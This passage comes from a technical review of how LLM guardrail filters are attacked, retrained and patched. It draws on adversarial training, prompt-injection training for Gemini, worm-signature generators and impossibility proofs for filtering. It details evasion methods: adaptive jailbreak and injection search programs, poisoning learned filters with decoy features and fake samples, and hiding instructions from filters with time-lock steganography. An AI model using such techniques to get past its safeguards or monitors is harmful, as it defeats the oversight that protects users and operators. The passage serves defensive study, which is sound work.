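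The experiments show little sign of full cycles. The fully trained guard in *Peer Pressure* held the attackers from 25% and 50% of training to 5.1% and 6.4%, compared with 9.3% for the final attacker, so it had not lost its resistance to the earlier methods. DARWIN's later guards also still resisted earlier attackers. FORK's results are less consistent. The attacker from the third update did best against three of the five guardrails, but an older attacker did best against the fourth and the newest did best against the fifth. An old approach can evidently regain some effectiveness against a later guardrail, although the differences again depend on a few tasks.

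The attackers kept improving in the jailbreak part of *Peer Pressure*. Their success rate against the original guard rose from 14% to 41%, while their success rate against the current guard averaged 11% with no clear trend. This means the attackers and the guard were improving at about the same pace. A company that saw only the 11% could easily conclude that the attackers had stopped improving, and stop updating its guard.

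A flat line can also mean the attacker has become stuck. Pahwa and colleagues found that a single attacker and guard tend to settle on one approach, after which both stop learning. The guard's training score can still rise because its opponent no longer tests it. In their jailbreak experiment, a single pair used an average of 3.1 of six kinds of technique, while the populations used 5.4. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) studies this narrowing in a loop that trains the attacker twice for every update to the defender.

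Testing with an outside attacker is a good way to check whether a training loop that seems to have converged really has. Qi and colleagues ran DARWIN's attacker against four models that other teams had trained in their own loops, three from MAGIC and one from LSA. It succeeded on 92% of harmful requests against the strongest model and on up to 100% against the others. It needed an average of 20.6 tries against the strongest model and 2.8 against the weakest.

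On this evidence, repeated rounds mostly increase the effort an attacker needs. They also make the guard better at stopping attacks that don't adapt to it, including some from unfamiliar families. No experiment reached a point where an attacker that kept adapting could no longer make progress.

### When cost and delay are enough

Defenders of fast patching can reply that a filter does not have to be unbeatable, because attackers have limited time and money, and many will give up if each success takes long enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* builds a safety argument on this idea. Red teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. A model then estimates how much real misuse would be prevented by requiring that much effort, and developers watch for new attacks after release so they can respond before the risk grows too large. *An Example Safety Case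 for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the paper behind the proposal, describes its estimate as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

Other controls can make even a modest filter hard to beat. Suppose each attempt on the bank's chatbot has a 3% chance of success and the bank suspends an account after five blocked messages. An attacker then has a 14% chance of succeeding with each account and needs about seven accounts per success. That would deter most people if every account required proof of identity, but almost nobody if the chatbot could be used anonymously.

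Repairing the filter quickly limits how often attackers can reuse a working method. If a new attack succeeds 20 times a day and the bank takes three days to notice it, a repair that takes one more day limits the total to 80 successes, whereas a two-week repair allows 340. Even an instant repair would come after the first 60, so beyond a certain point the bank gains more from noticing attacks sooner than from writing filters faster.

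All of this assumes that the bank can tolerate the first few successful attacks, which is the condition Peng and colleagues attach to rapid response. If the agent can move money, the bank also needs a safeguard that still works when the filter fails, such as asking the customer to confirm every new payee.

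## Evidence from adversarial training and classifier patching

Generated filters are too new to have a long record of attack and repair, but two older methods have one. Adversarial training trains a model on attacks made against it, and patching corrects known mistakes in a finished model. Work on both shows how far a repair tends to generalize beyond the failures that prompted it, and what else it changes.

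### The objective of adversarial training

An image classifier can mistake one object for another after changes too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the defender's aim as

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the formula, x is an image, y is its correct label, and δ is a change to the image. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example shifting each colour value by at most 8 on a 0–255 scale. The loss L grows as the model, with weights θ, gives less probability to the correct label. The inner maximum is therefore the loss under the most damaging change in S. E averages this worst-case loss over images from D, the distribution the model is meant to handle. The outer minimisation chooses the weights that make this average as low as possible.

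Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image slightly to raise the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves S. They then trained the model on the changed images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, their model classified 46% of attacked images correctly.

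A value near zero would mean that almost no permitted change fools the model. But the attack used in training may miss the worst change, and the value doesn't measure robustness to changes outside S, such as rotating the picture. For text, even defining S is hard. At the bank, it would contain every rewording of a request that keeps the request's aim, and no one can list those rewordings or measure their distance from the original. DARWIN's training objective has much the same form, but DARWIN needs a separate model to discard rewordings whose meaning has changed.

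### Two problems from image models

Training an ordinary image classifier for longer usually helps or does no harm. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can increase the error rate under attack, a problem called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, this error rate fell to 43.2% partway through training and then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on the training images kept falling. On the much larger ImageNet, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Computing new attacks at every training step did not prevent overfitting, because the attacks always altered the same images.

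The remedy was to stop early. Doing so brought the 2017 method level with almost all the newer methods that had claimed to improve on it, so much of the apparent progress had come from stopping at a good moment. (The 43.2% is slightly flattering, since it comes from the moment that did best on the test set itself.)

The other problem is weak transfer between types of attack. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 model against tiny changes to every pixel, and it classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between that attack and larger changes to a few pixels. It fell to 8.7% when the alternative was small shifts and rotations.

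Training on both types raised these figures to 61.1% and 65.7%, though models trained on several types usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained on one. An attacker who combined both types, mixing a slight rotation with slight pixel changes, cut the 65.7% to 56.0%.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, in a simple artificial task, no classifier can withstand both attacks in some pairs of attack types. The data contain one strong clue to the right answer and many weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong clue withstands tiny changes to all the clues but fails when the strong clue is changed a lot. The reverse is true of a classifier that adds up the weak clues. Averaged over the two attacks, no classifier can do better than chance. The proof does not show that this conflict is inevitable for real images, which are far more complicated.

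Both problems persist, although the models have improved. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed 186 robust image models published up to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 75.3% of attacked images and 93.6% of unaltered ones, while the best ordinary model correctly classified 99.5% of unaltered images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates from a small test that people would classify about 90% of the attacked images correctly, so the highest achievable accuracy on them is probably well below 100%.

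Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) still treat robust overfitting as a known problem in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, and consider training on large numbers of synthetic images arguably the best remedy so far. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a different training objective avoids robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. Progress in defending against several attack types at once has been slower. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes trade-offs between types of robustness as inherent, and *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) calls the gains from existing methods limited.

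### People searching for failures in text

Small changes to a sentence can alter its meaning, so some researchers paid people to find failures in text classifiers. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) did this in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* with a classifier that flags offensive messages. Crowdworkers tried to get messages that they considered offensive past the classifier. They could earn up to five points, with two tries at each point, and saw the classifier's verdict after every try. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the classifier and let workers attack the new version.

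Over three rounds, the workers' average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then to 1.6. The researchers retrained once more and changed the task to continuing an existing conversation, and the average score rose to 2.89. Workers could now write a reply that was harmless by itself but cruel as an answer to the previous message, which the earlier rounds had not covered.

Extra data alone does not explain the classifier's improvement. Dinan and colleagues trained a second classifier on 3,000 offensive messages that people had written without trying to fool a classifier. On held-out attacks from the three rounds, this second classifier had an F1 score of 41.8%, compared with 67.6% for the classifier from the loop. The loop also made the classifier flag more inoffensive comments. On its original test of comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, it caught somewhat more of the offensive comments than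 before, but the share of its flags that were wrong rose from 15% to 29%.

Three rounds may also be too few to judge such a loop. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on a different task, deciding whether a statement follows from a paragraph. One group of workers wrote examples with no model to fool, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 examples about the same ten paragraphs. The test set contained nearly 1,000 examples that experts wrote without trying to fool any model.

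For the first four rounds, the ordinary examples produced the most accurate model. By the end, the adversarial examples, which were aimed at the retrained model, produced a model that was 84.4% accurate, compared with about 79% for the ordinary ones, or 26% fewer errors. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial examples were more varied and contained fewer accidental clues to the answer, but each cost about twice as much to collect.

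The benefit was mostly limited to the ten paragraphs. On two outside test sets, the final models from all three groups did about as well as the model had before this training. A pipeline could likewise improve steadily for 20 rounds on one company's known attacks but gain little against attacks in another setting.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how long it takes to find a failure. Their paper, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), describes a language model that continues short stories and a classifier that must stop any continuation in which someone gets hurt. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, either unaided or with software that helped them revise their attempts:

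| Average time to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time attackers needed to find a failure, without making the classifier worse on ordinary stories. A contractor using the software would find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, down from 37. But the software offset most of this gain. Contractors who used it against the trained classifier took only six minutes longer to find a failure than contractors without it had taken against the untrained one. The software dates from 2022, and automated attackers have improved a great deal since then.

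### Training Gemini against prompt injections

Google DeepMind later used automated attackers to train a commercial model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) studies an assistant that reads emails and calendar entries in which an attacker has planted text. The conversation also contains a private detail, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds if the assistant uses a tool to send that detail to the attacker, who does not know it in advance. The same planted text has to work across many conversations.

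To make training data, the team generated varied conversations involving many tools. Attack programs then searched for planted texts that worked, and another program expanded these into thousands more. For each successful attack, the team produced a safe answer that carried out the user's request and ignored the planted text. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning to train it on attacks. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

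Replaying old attacks suggested a great success. Shi and colleagues took 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, involving five tools absent from the training data. The attack success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The team then ran three attack programs afresh against the new model:

| Attack program | Email tool: Gemini 2.0 | Email tool: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar tool: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar tool: Gemini 2.5 |
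|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (sees only the model's responses) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic (also sees probabilities) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (also sees probabilities) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points, but an attacker would choose the program that works best. TAP found its best text for each tool after 2,160 queries to Gemini 2.5, fewer than it had needed against the older model. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overrated the new model if they had only replayed old attacks. Adaptation accounts for only part of the gap between 18% and 94.6%, because the 18% is an average over many texts, while the table reports the best text each program found.

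The effect of the training is also hard to isolate because Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made attacks in ordinary language harder to suppress. In their experience, models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

They report no noticeable loss of general ability, and Gemini 2.5 scored as well as other leading models on a public ranking based on people's preferences. This is evidence against the common view that adversarial training always makes a model worse. A general ranking could still miss a narrow loss, such as the one Li and colleagues found in StruQ, which refused harmless questions because of their position in the prompt.

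In the calendar case, a short warning in the prompt against revealing private information worked better than the training. TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.0 was 10.8% with the warning alone and 6.2% with both the warning and the training. But a warning like this could also stop the bank's agent from sending a customer's address to her insurer when she asks it to. Shi and colleagues say the warning probably works better in their simple scenario, where the attacker needs only one extra tool call, than in more complicated ones.

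They had tested eight such defences on Gemini 2.0 against each of the three programs. Attacks tuned to the defence did at least as well as replayed ones in 16 of the 24 combinations. In the other eight, the replayed attacks did better, possibly because the defence gave the attack program misleading feedback without making the model much safer. A release gate therefore needs to include both tuned and replayed attacks.

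Newer training loops have not made models safe from adaptive attacks either. In 2026, DARWIN's attacker succeeded against the MAGIC models.

### Repairing one fault at a time

Adversarial training changes a model's response to many inputs at once, while patching targets a particular fault and is meant to leave other behavior unchanged. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, built AdaTest for this kind of patching. A language model proposes new test cases that resemble known failures, and a person keeps the valid ones and sorts them by topic. Developers then fine-tune the faulty model on the failures and run the search again to find any new faults the repair introduced.

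Users found five to ten times as many faults with AdaTest as with earlier methods. AdaTest's proposals resemble the attack variants in *Rapid Response*, but a person checks the labels, and the second search is designed to find side effects. If the bank had trained its filter to block poems that ask for the system prompt, this search would test whether the filter also blocks harmless birthday rhymes.

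Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, let developers write the correction as a sentence. A patch for a classifier of product reviews might state that a two-star review is negative. For an input x and a patch p, the corrected output is

g(x, p) · I(x, p) + (1 − g(x, p)) · f(x).

Here f(x) is the original model's output as a set of probabilities, and I(x, p) is its output when it takes the patch into account. The gate g(x, p), between 0 and 1, is the estimated probability that the patch applies. When the gate is close to 0, the original output stands. Adding one to seven patches raised accuracy by roughly one to four percentage points on parts of a review dataset, and fine-tuning could take up to 100 labelled examples to match those gains.

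This is close to the written policies that Promptfoo generates. The separate gate is useful because developers can test it by itself and measure how often a patch applies where it shouldn't. But unlike reviewers, who don't reword their reviews to escape a patch, an attacker could look for requests that the gate wrongly treats as unrelated.

Many teams edit the main model's prompt. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five people who build products on language models, and most preferred this approach because it is quick and cheap. One had considered separate filters but put the guardrails in the system prompt, partly to avoid delay. Nothing restricts when an instruction added this way applies, so it can affect any later conversation.

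### Counting what an update breaks

A higher overall score can hide regressions, which *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) calls negative flips. The negative flip rate is the share of all tested cases that are negative flips.

Suppose the bank tests two versions of its filter on 10,000 messages. The old version judges 9,500 correctly and the new one 9,600, but 150 of the old version's correct verdicts are now wrong:

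| | New version correct | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The negative flip rate is 150 ÷ 10,000, or 1.5%. The update also corrected 250 old mistakes, a positive flip rate of 2.5%, so accuracy rose by one percentage point, from 95% to 96%. The accuracy figures alone don't show that 150 of the 400 mistakes after the update, or 37.5%, are new.

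The harm from an update depends on which messages flipped. If the 10,000 messages include 200 attacks in verse, and all 150 negative flips are among them, the update now lets through most of an attack family that the bank thought it had dealt with. If the flips are harmless messages, customers find that requests that used to work are now blocked. The bank should therefore count the two groups separately. At its volume of traffic, a flip rate of 1.5% among harmless messages alone would newly block about 1,500 requests a day.

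Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are in Your Model!*, found negative flips throughout GLUE, a widely used set of language tasks. Both they and Yan and colleagues reduced these flips with distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs. Yan and colleagues gave extra weight to examples the old model had classified correctly, so that the new model would be less likely to copy the old one's mistakes. Averaging the outputs of several models also reduced negative flips, because errors peculiar to one model tend to cancel out. Running several guardrail classifiers on every message would add cost and perhaps delay.

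### Past findings as regression tests

A regression test is a stored case with a known correct verdict that developers rerun after every change. To turn the verse attack into one, the bank would store the tester's message, the verdict "block", several variants and the name of the attack family. It would also store some harmless rhymes, each with the verdict "allow". If the filter's verdicts vary from run to run, each case needs several runs and a minimum pass rate.

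Lee and Kahng observe that red teaming is often a separate, occasional exercise whose results seldom enter a lasting test suite. Their system saves every failure a developer labels, generates similar cases for quick labelling, and tests each revised prompt on the growing collection. In a study with 16 participants, people using the system built larger test sets and wrote more specific instructions than people using a simpler tool.

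The tests have to run even when nobody has changed the filter. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists instability under change among six risks for products in fields such as healthcare. An assistant's behaviour can change without any change to the product's code, for example when a supplier releases a new model version or a company revises the documents the assistant consults. At the bank, a new main model might answer disguised requests that the old one had refused, exposing a gap in the filter that had never mattered before.

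Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. With a limit such as Sangfor's five points per update, a filter could lose four points on an old attack family at every update and still pass each time. Comparing each version with the best earlier score on that family would reveal the loss. Some expected verdicts also go out of date. If the bank publishes its refund rules, the tests that require the filter to protect them have to change.

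Passing the whole suite shows that a filter has kept its old repairs, but it is weak evidence about attacks outside the suite. The suite contains known failures, and developers have usually used the same failures to build the filter. If the release gate requires a perfect score, every released filter has one, whether it would stop 90% of next month's attacks or 10%. Google DeepMind's replay shows the problem most clearly, because it included tools absent from the training data, and a fresh search still broke the model. Adding more old cases would not solve this, and repeatedly tuning against the suite would make its score even less informative.

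### What carries over to separate filters

The evidence from adversarial training applies most directly to fine-tuned guards, which are classifiers trained on attacks. Rice and colleagues' results suggest that a team fine-tuning a guard should save several versions during training and use held-out attacks to choose between them. Early stopping doesn't apply to text patterns and written policies, but they can still cause negative flips, for instance when a pipeline merges two policies and the new wording no longer covers an old attack.

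The tendency to protect mainly against familiar attacks also carries over to guardrails, since it appears in work on images, offensive messages and prompt injections. The percentages from the image work do not carry over, because they depend on exact limits on how much each pixel can change, and text has no agreed equivalent. The proof about mutually exclusive attacks does not show that a guard must choose between resisting, say, attacks written in verse and attacks with misspellings.

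Retraining the main model can affect every answer it gives. A separate filter leaves the answers it passes unchanged, and its drawbacks are delay and wrongly blocked content. A trained model can respond more precisely, however. Gemini 2.5 often ignored the planted instruction and still summarised the email, whereas a filter that blocks the whole email also prevents the user from getting the summary.

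Attacks collected against one filter may also help to train its replacement. When Wallace and colleagues used their examples to train a different, newer model, it scored 85.8% with the examples from the retrained-model group and 83.1% with the ordinary ones. This advantage was about half as large as for the model that the workers had been trying to fool. The bank should therefore keep its labelled attacks and their harmless twins even after it retires the filter they were collected for.

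## Theory and precedent from automatic attack signatures

Network security teams faced a similar race in the 2000s against worms, programs that exploit software flaws to copy themselves from machine to machine. The Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines in ten minutes (Costa, Crowcroft et al., *Vigilante*, 2005). Defenders relied on signatures, byte patterns that a monitoring system looks for in network traffic. Experts typically wrote a signature hours or days after a worm appeared (Newsome, Karp and Song, *Polygraph*, 2005). Researchers therefore built software to write signatures automatically, and soon worked out how attackers could defeat it.

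### Signatures learned from samples

The first signature generators looked for one long string of bytes that every copy of a worm contained. A worm can evade them by encrypting its code differently each time it spreads. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that such a worm still has to trigger a particular flaw, which usually requires certain fixed bytes. This was true of nearly all of the more than 15 flaws they examined. Each fixed string may be only two or three bytes long, so it also appears in harmless traffic, but several seldom appear there together.

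The Polygraph system compared a pool of suspicious traffic with a pool of harmless traffic and produced three kinds of signature. One required a set of strings in any order, another required them in a fixed order, and the third gave each string a score and blocked traffic whose total exceeded a threshold.

The text patterns that pipelines now generate for chatbots work much like Polygraph's signatures. Polygraph was possible because every worm that exploits a given program flaw must include certain bytes, but a person who wants the bank's system prompt doesn't have to use the word "poem" or "instructions".

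### Filters derived from the attacked program

Costa and colleagues thought nobody would deploy automatic worm defences unless false positives were negligible, because a bad signature could block normal traffic across a whole network. Their system, Vigilante, therefore analysed the attacked program instead of the traffic. Some machines ran a slower version of the program that tracked all data arriving from the network. If the program was about to run that data as code, the machine sent out an alert containing the messages responsible.

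Every machine that received the alert replayed the messages in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the program, and ignored the alert if the failure did not recur. Otherwise, it built its own filter from the sequence of instructions the program had executed. Because every machine checked the alerts itself, an attacker could not use false ones to make the system block harmless traffic.

A filter built from one path misses attacks that reach the same flaw by another. Costa, Castro and colleagues (2007), in *Bouncer*, extended the method to cover more paths. Their software treats the bytes of an attack message as unknowns b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on, and records a condition wherever the program's next step depends on them. In their worked example, a program fails if the third byte is 1 and at least 1,013 non-zero bytes follow it. The sample attack had 1,500 non-zero bytes after the third, so the first filter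 was

b₀ > 0, b₁ > 0, b₂ = 1, bᵢ ≠ 0 for 2 < i < 1503, and b₁₅₀₃ = 0.

This stops only attacks of exactly that length. Bouncer then replaced the conditions on length with the shortest message that causes the failure, and dropped the conditions on b₀ and b₁ because the program fails whatever their values. This left

b₂ = 1 and bᵢ ≠ 0 for 2 < i < 1016,

which matches every attack on the flaw and nothing else.

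Bouncer cannot always reach such an exact result, because finding all the dangerous inputs is very hard when a program contains loops. By design, it blocks only messages that can exploit the flaw, though it may miss some attacks. Costa and colleagues tested it on flaws in four real programs, and their code analysis showed that the filters for two of the flaws missed no attacks.

These methods work because a program and its flaw together define which inputs are attacks, as Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006) explain in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*. There is no such definition of a harmful request to a chatbot. Software can test precisely whether network data is about to run as code, but judges disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and the same question may be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. The analysis also depends on the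 program's branches. A language model performs much the same arithmetic on every message, so tracing its steps does not produce a short list of conditions that separates the verse attack from a birthday rhyme.

Some chatbot failures do have an exact test. If the bank puts a canary word in its system prompt, software can detect leaks of the prompt by checking every answer for that word. This check produces hardly any false positives, but it may miss an answer that paraphrases the prompt.

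### How many mistakes an attacker can force

Without access to the program, a generator has to learn from samples. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, proved how much an attacker can slow this learning. They assume the true signature is a set of n features, all of which appear in every attack. The attacker adds decoys for each feature, so the learner has r equally plausible candidates for each and rⁿ possible signatures. The learner classifies one sample at a time, finds out whether it was right, and updates. The attacker knows how the learner works but cannot falsify the labels or change the true signature.

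In the simplest case, the true signature is one of 1,024 features, and the attacker can put any subset of them in a sample. The attacker sends a sample containing 512. Calling it an attack is a mistake if the true feature is among the 512 left out, and calling it harmless is a mistake if the true feature is among the 512 included. Either way, 512 candidates remain for which the learner was wrong, and the attacker can split those in half again. After ten rounds (1,024 = 2¹⁰), one feature remains for which every answer was a mistake. A learner that always sides with the majority of the remaining candidates never makes more than ten mistakes.

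In general, an attacker can force at least n log₂ r mistakes, or half that number on average if the learner makes random choices. These are worst cases, because a real attacker doesn't get to choose the true feature after seeing the learner's answers. The number of mistakes rises steeply if the learner must avoid one kind of error altogether:

| Mistakes an attacker can force (r = 1,024) | One true feature | Two true features |
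|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of error allowed | 10 | 20 |
| No harmless sample blocked | 1,023 | 2,046 |
| No attack missed | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |

A learner that must never block a harmless sample has to wait until it is certain a sample is an attack, and an attacker can arrange for each attack to rule out only one decoy. If the learner must instead never miss an attack, it has to block everything that could still be one, and each harmless sample may rule out only one possible signature. The bank needs a very low false positive rate, so its pipeline may have to miss many attacks before it learns to stop them.

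Pattern learning is easier when attacks have little in common with normal traffic. Suppose the true signature has ten features, each with 1,024 candidates. The bound is then 100 mistakes. If no more than half of those ten features ever appear together in normal traffic, the bound falls to ten for a learner that adds up weighted features. That learner has to be right only about attacks and the kinds of harmless message that regularly occur.

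Venkataraman and colleagues note that learning may never finish if the attacker can change the true signature. Jailbreak writers can do this by switching to another technique, so the bank's pipeline may have to start learning again each time. Ten mistakes, or even 100, might be tolerable if the pipeline then had the right answer permanently, but it may make more mistakes after each switch.

### Misleading the learning loop

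Attackers can also design their attack samples to mislead a signature generator. In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song attacked their own generator, Polygraph, using only genuine worm samples with correct labels. The samples shared many irrelevant features, so a signature that required every shared feature included the irrelevant ones. An attacker could then evade the signature by leaving one of those out of the worm, and could repeat this after each update.

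One simulation modeled an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, with 1,000 addresses collecting samples and every new signature reaching all machines instantly. An ordinary worm that varied its code infected 4,990 machines (about 0.5%) before the generator had the five samples it needed. A worm with 400 irrelevant features infected 330,000 (33%).

Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, planted fake samples instead. Their simulated worm accompanied each real attack with one or two messages that looked similar but could not exploit the flaw. Polygraph's developers had reported that it still worked when 80% of the suspicious pool was unrelated traffic. Purpose-made fakes did more damage with a smaller share:

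| Fakes per real attack | Share of the pool | Runs with no useful signature, first version of the fakes | Runs with no useful signature, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 44% | 20% |
| Two | 67% | 62% | 85% |

The researchers did only 45 runs with the first version and 20 with the second, and they had to rebuild Polygraph from its published description. In another test with one fake per attack, the scoring signature could either block 11.7% of harmless traffic or miss every copy of the worm.

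A guardrail that learns from live traffic could fail in both ways. Suppose the bank retrains its filter on messages that its output check has caught, and an attacker mentions mortgages in every attack. The filter may then block customers who ask about mortgages and miss the same attack when it mentions savings. If nobody checked AdaptiveGuard's labels, the attacker could also train it to treat harmless messages as attacks by sending it unfamiliar ones.

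Confirming every finding keeps out planted fakes. A person can do this, as at Sangfor, or software can replay the message against a copy of the chatbot, much as Vigilante replayed its alerts. Confirmation does not solve the mortgage problem, because those attacks are real. Newsome and colleagues recommended working out which features make an attack succeed. The bank could do this by removing parts of the message and trying again. If the attack still works without the mention of a mortgage, the filter should not treat mortgages as a sign of an attack. Adding harmless messages about mortgages to the training data would also weaken the false clue.

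Using fewer features also helps. Hamsa, a rival generator, stopped adding features once its signature rarely matched harmless traffic. Newsome and colleagues describe one attack in which Hamsa missed 5% of worms after 100 samples, while Polygraph missed 70%. They also assume that each update uses all earlier samples, because otherwise an attacker could keep the generator from ever reaching a correct signature.

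A release gate should catch a filter that blocks mortgage questions, as long as the gate's harmless test messages are typical of what customers send. Polygraph proposes using traffic recorded before attackers could have known about the flaw. But a patient attacker can plant misleading harmless messages long before finding a flaw to exploit. The bank should therefore limit how many messages any one customer contributes to the test set, and have someone read a sample of the set.

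### What a new filter gives away

Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) compared five Microsoft programs before and after security updates. Their software used the differences to automatically generate exploits for the patched flaws. They warned that because Windows Update delivered patches gradually, attackers who received a patch early could use it to attack machines that had not yet received it.

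Errata Security's blog post *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) called the paper overstated because the software automated only one of the many steps needed to produce a fully working exploit from a patch, and only in certain cases. The post also noted that hackers had been studying patches by hand for some time, so the dispute was about how much of the work software could do.

An attacker usually can't download the bank's filter, but can send it the same messages before and after an update. If the filter starts blocking harmless limericks, an attack written in verse has probably worked for someone. The attacker can then try verse on other companies' chatbots, which is a reason for a supplier to update all its customers at once. Knowing that verse worked also helps the attacker against the bank itself, because a filter, unlike a software patch, leaves the underlying weakness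 in place.

### Theoretical limits on filtering language models

More recently, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examined in *LLM Censorship* whether any filter could reliably screen a language model. They begin with Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none does. A filter therefore cannot correctly identify every malicious program in a model's inputs or outputs.

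The theorem concerns ideal computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real ones. It also does not rule out filters that make only one kind of mistake, such as a filter that blocks every program it cannot prove safe.

The second result covers texts of limited length. It assumes that a user can have the model encode its answer by any reversible rule, and that the filter receives only the encoded answer. An encoded forbidden text should count as forbidden if the user can decode it. But for any forbidden text y and any permitted text z, some reversible rule turns y into z, so z could be an encoding of y. A filter with no information about which rules the user knows must therefore block every answer or none.

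This assumes that the model can apply any such rule without error. To disguise a forbidden answer as a particular innocent one, the user would also have to know both in advance. Ordinary encryption doesn't require that knowledge, but it usually produces gibberish, which the bank could block. Glukhov and colleagues note that a service can also restrict its model to pre-approved answers, which makes the model much less useful. Even a filter that judged each answer correctly could fail if a user collected harmless pieces in separate conversations and combined them. The researchers therefore recommend standard security measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

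Encrypted text doesn't have to look like gibberish, as Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. A language model writes by choosing at random among likely next words. Their construction replaces the random choices with encrypted data, so the text still reads normally, but anyone who knows the generating model can recover the data. The key is the answer to a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve:

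s = r^(2^t) mod n.

Here n is the product of two large secret primes p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without p and q, finding s requires starting with r and squaring t times in a row, and cryptographers assume that extra processors cannot speed this up. The puzzle's maker can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), and then needs far fewer steps. If the main model has time for t squarings and the filter does not, the model can read the hidden instruction but the filter cannot even detect it.

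Ball and colleagues prove several versions of this result, and each depends on different assumptions:

| Result | What it assumes | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Glukhov and colleagues, programs | Unlimited memory | A filter that judges every program correctly |
| Glukhov and colleagues, encoded answers | A model that can apply any reversible rule, and a filter that doesn't know the rule | An output filter that blocks all forbidden texts and allows any others |
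| Ball and colleagues, hidden prompts | Time-lock puzzles, and a model that solves and obeys them | Reliable prompt filters that run much faster than the model |
| Ball and colleagues, prompts with keys | Standard encryption, and a model that holds a secret key for decoding the attacker's prompts | Any reliable prompt filter with a practical running time |
| Ball and colleagues, outputs | Time-lock puzzles, and harm that neither the model nor the filter can check directly | Reliable output filters, including some slower than the model |

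A further theorem extends the result on prompts to filters that rewrite them, if a hidden mark in the text can survive the rewriting.

The assumption that filters are faster than the model is realistic, since Uber gives its filters about a tenth of a second. The assumption about the model is much less realistic, because the proof constructs a model that looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds, but does not show that the bank's model would do this. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

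The output theorem matters most where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They say output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A word-for-word copy of the bank's system prompt falls into this easier category.

None of these theorems sets a minimum attack success rate for a real guardrail, so a filter may still stop most of the attacks it receives. They do rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible model. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, which Fomin's classifiers already use, although that access does not guarantee safety either. The theorems also do not rule out exact limits on what an agent can do. If the bank's payment system caps the amount transferred per day, the cap holds whatever instruction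 the model has read.

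## Records from deployed guardrails

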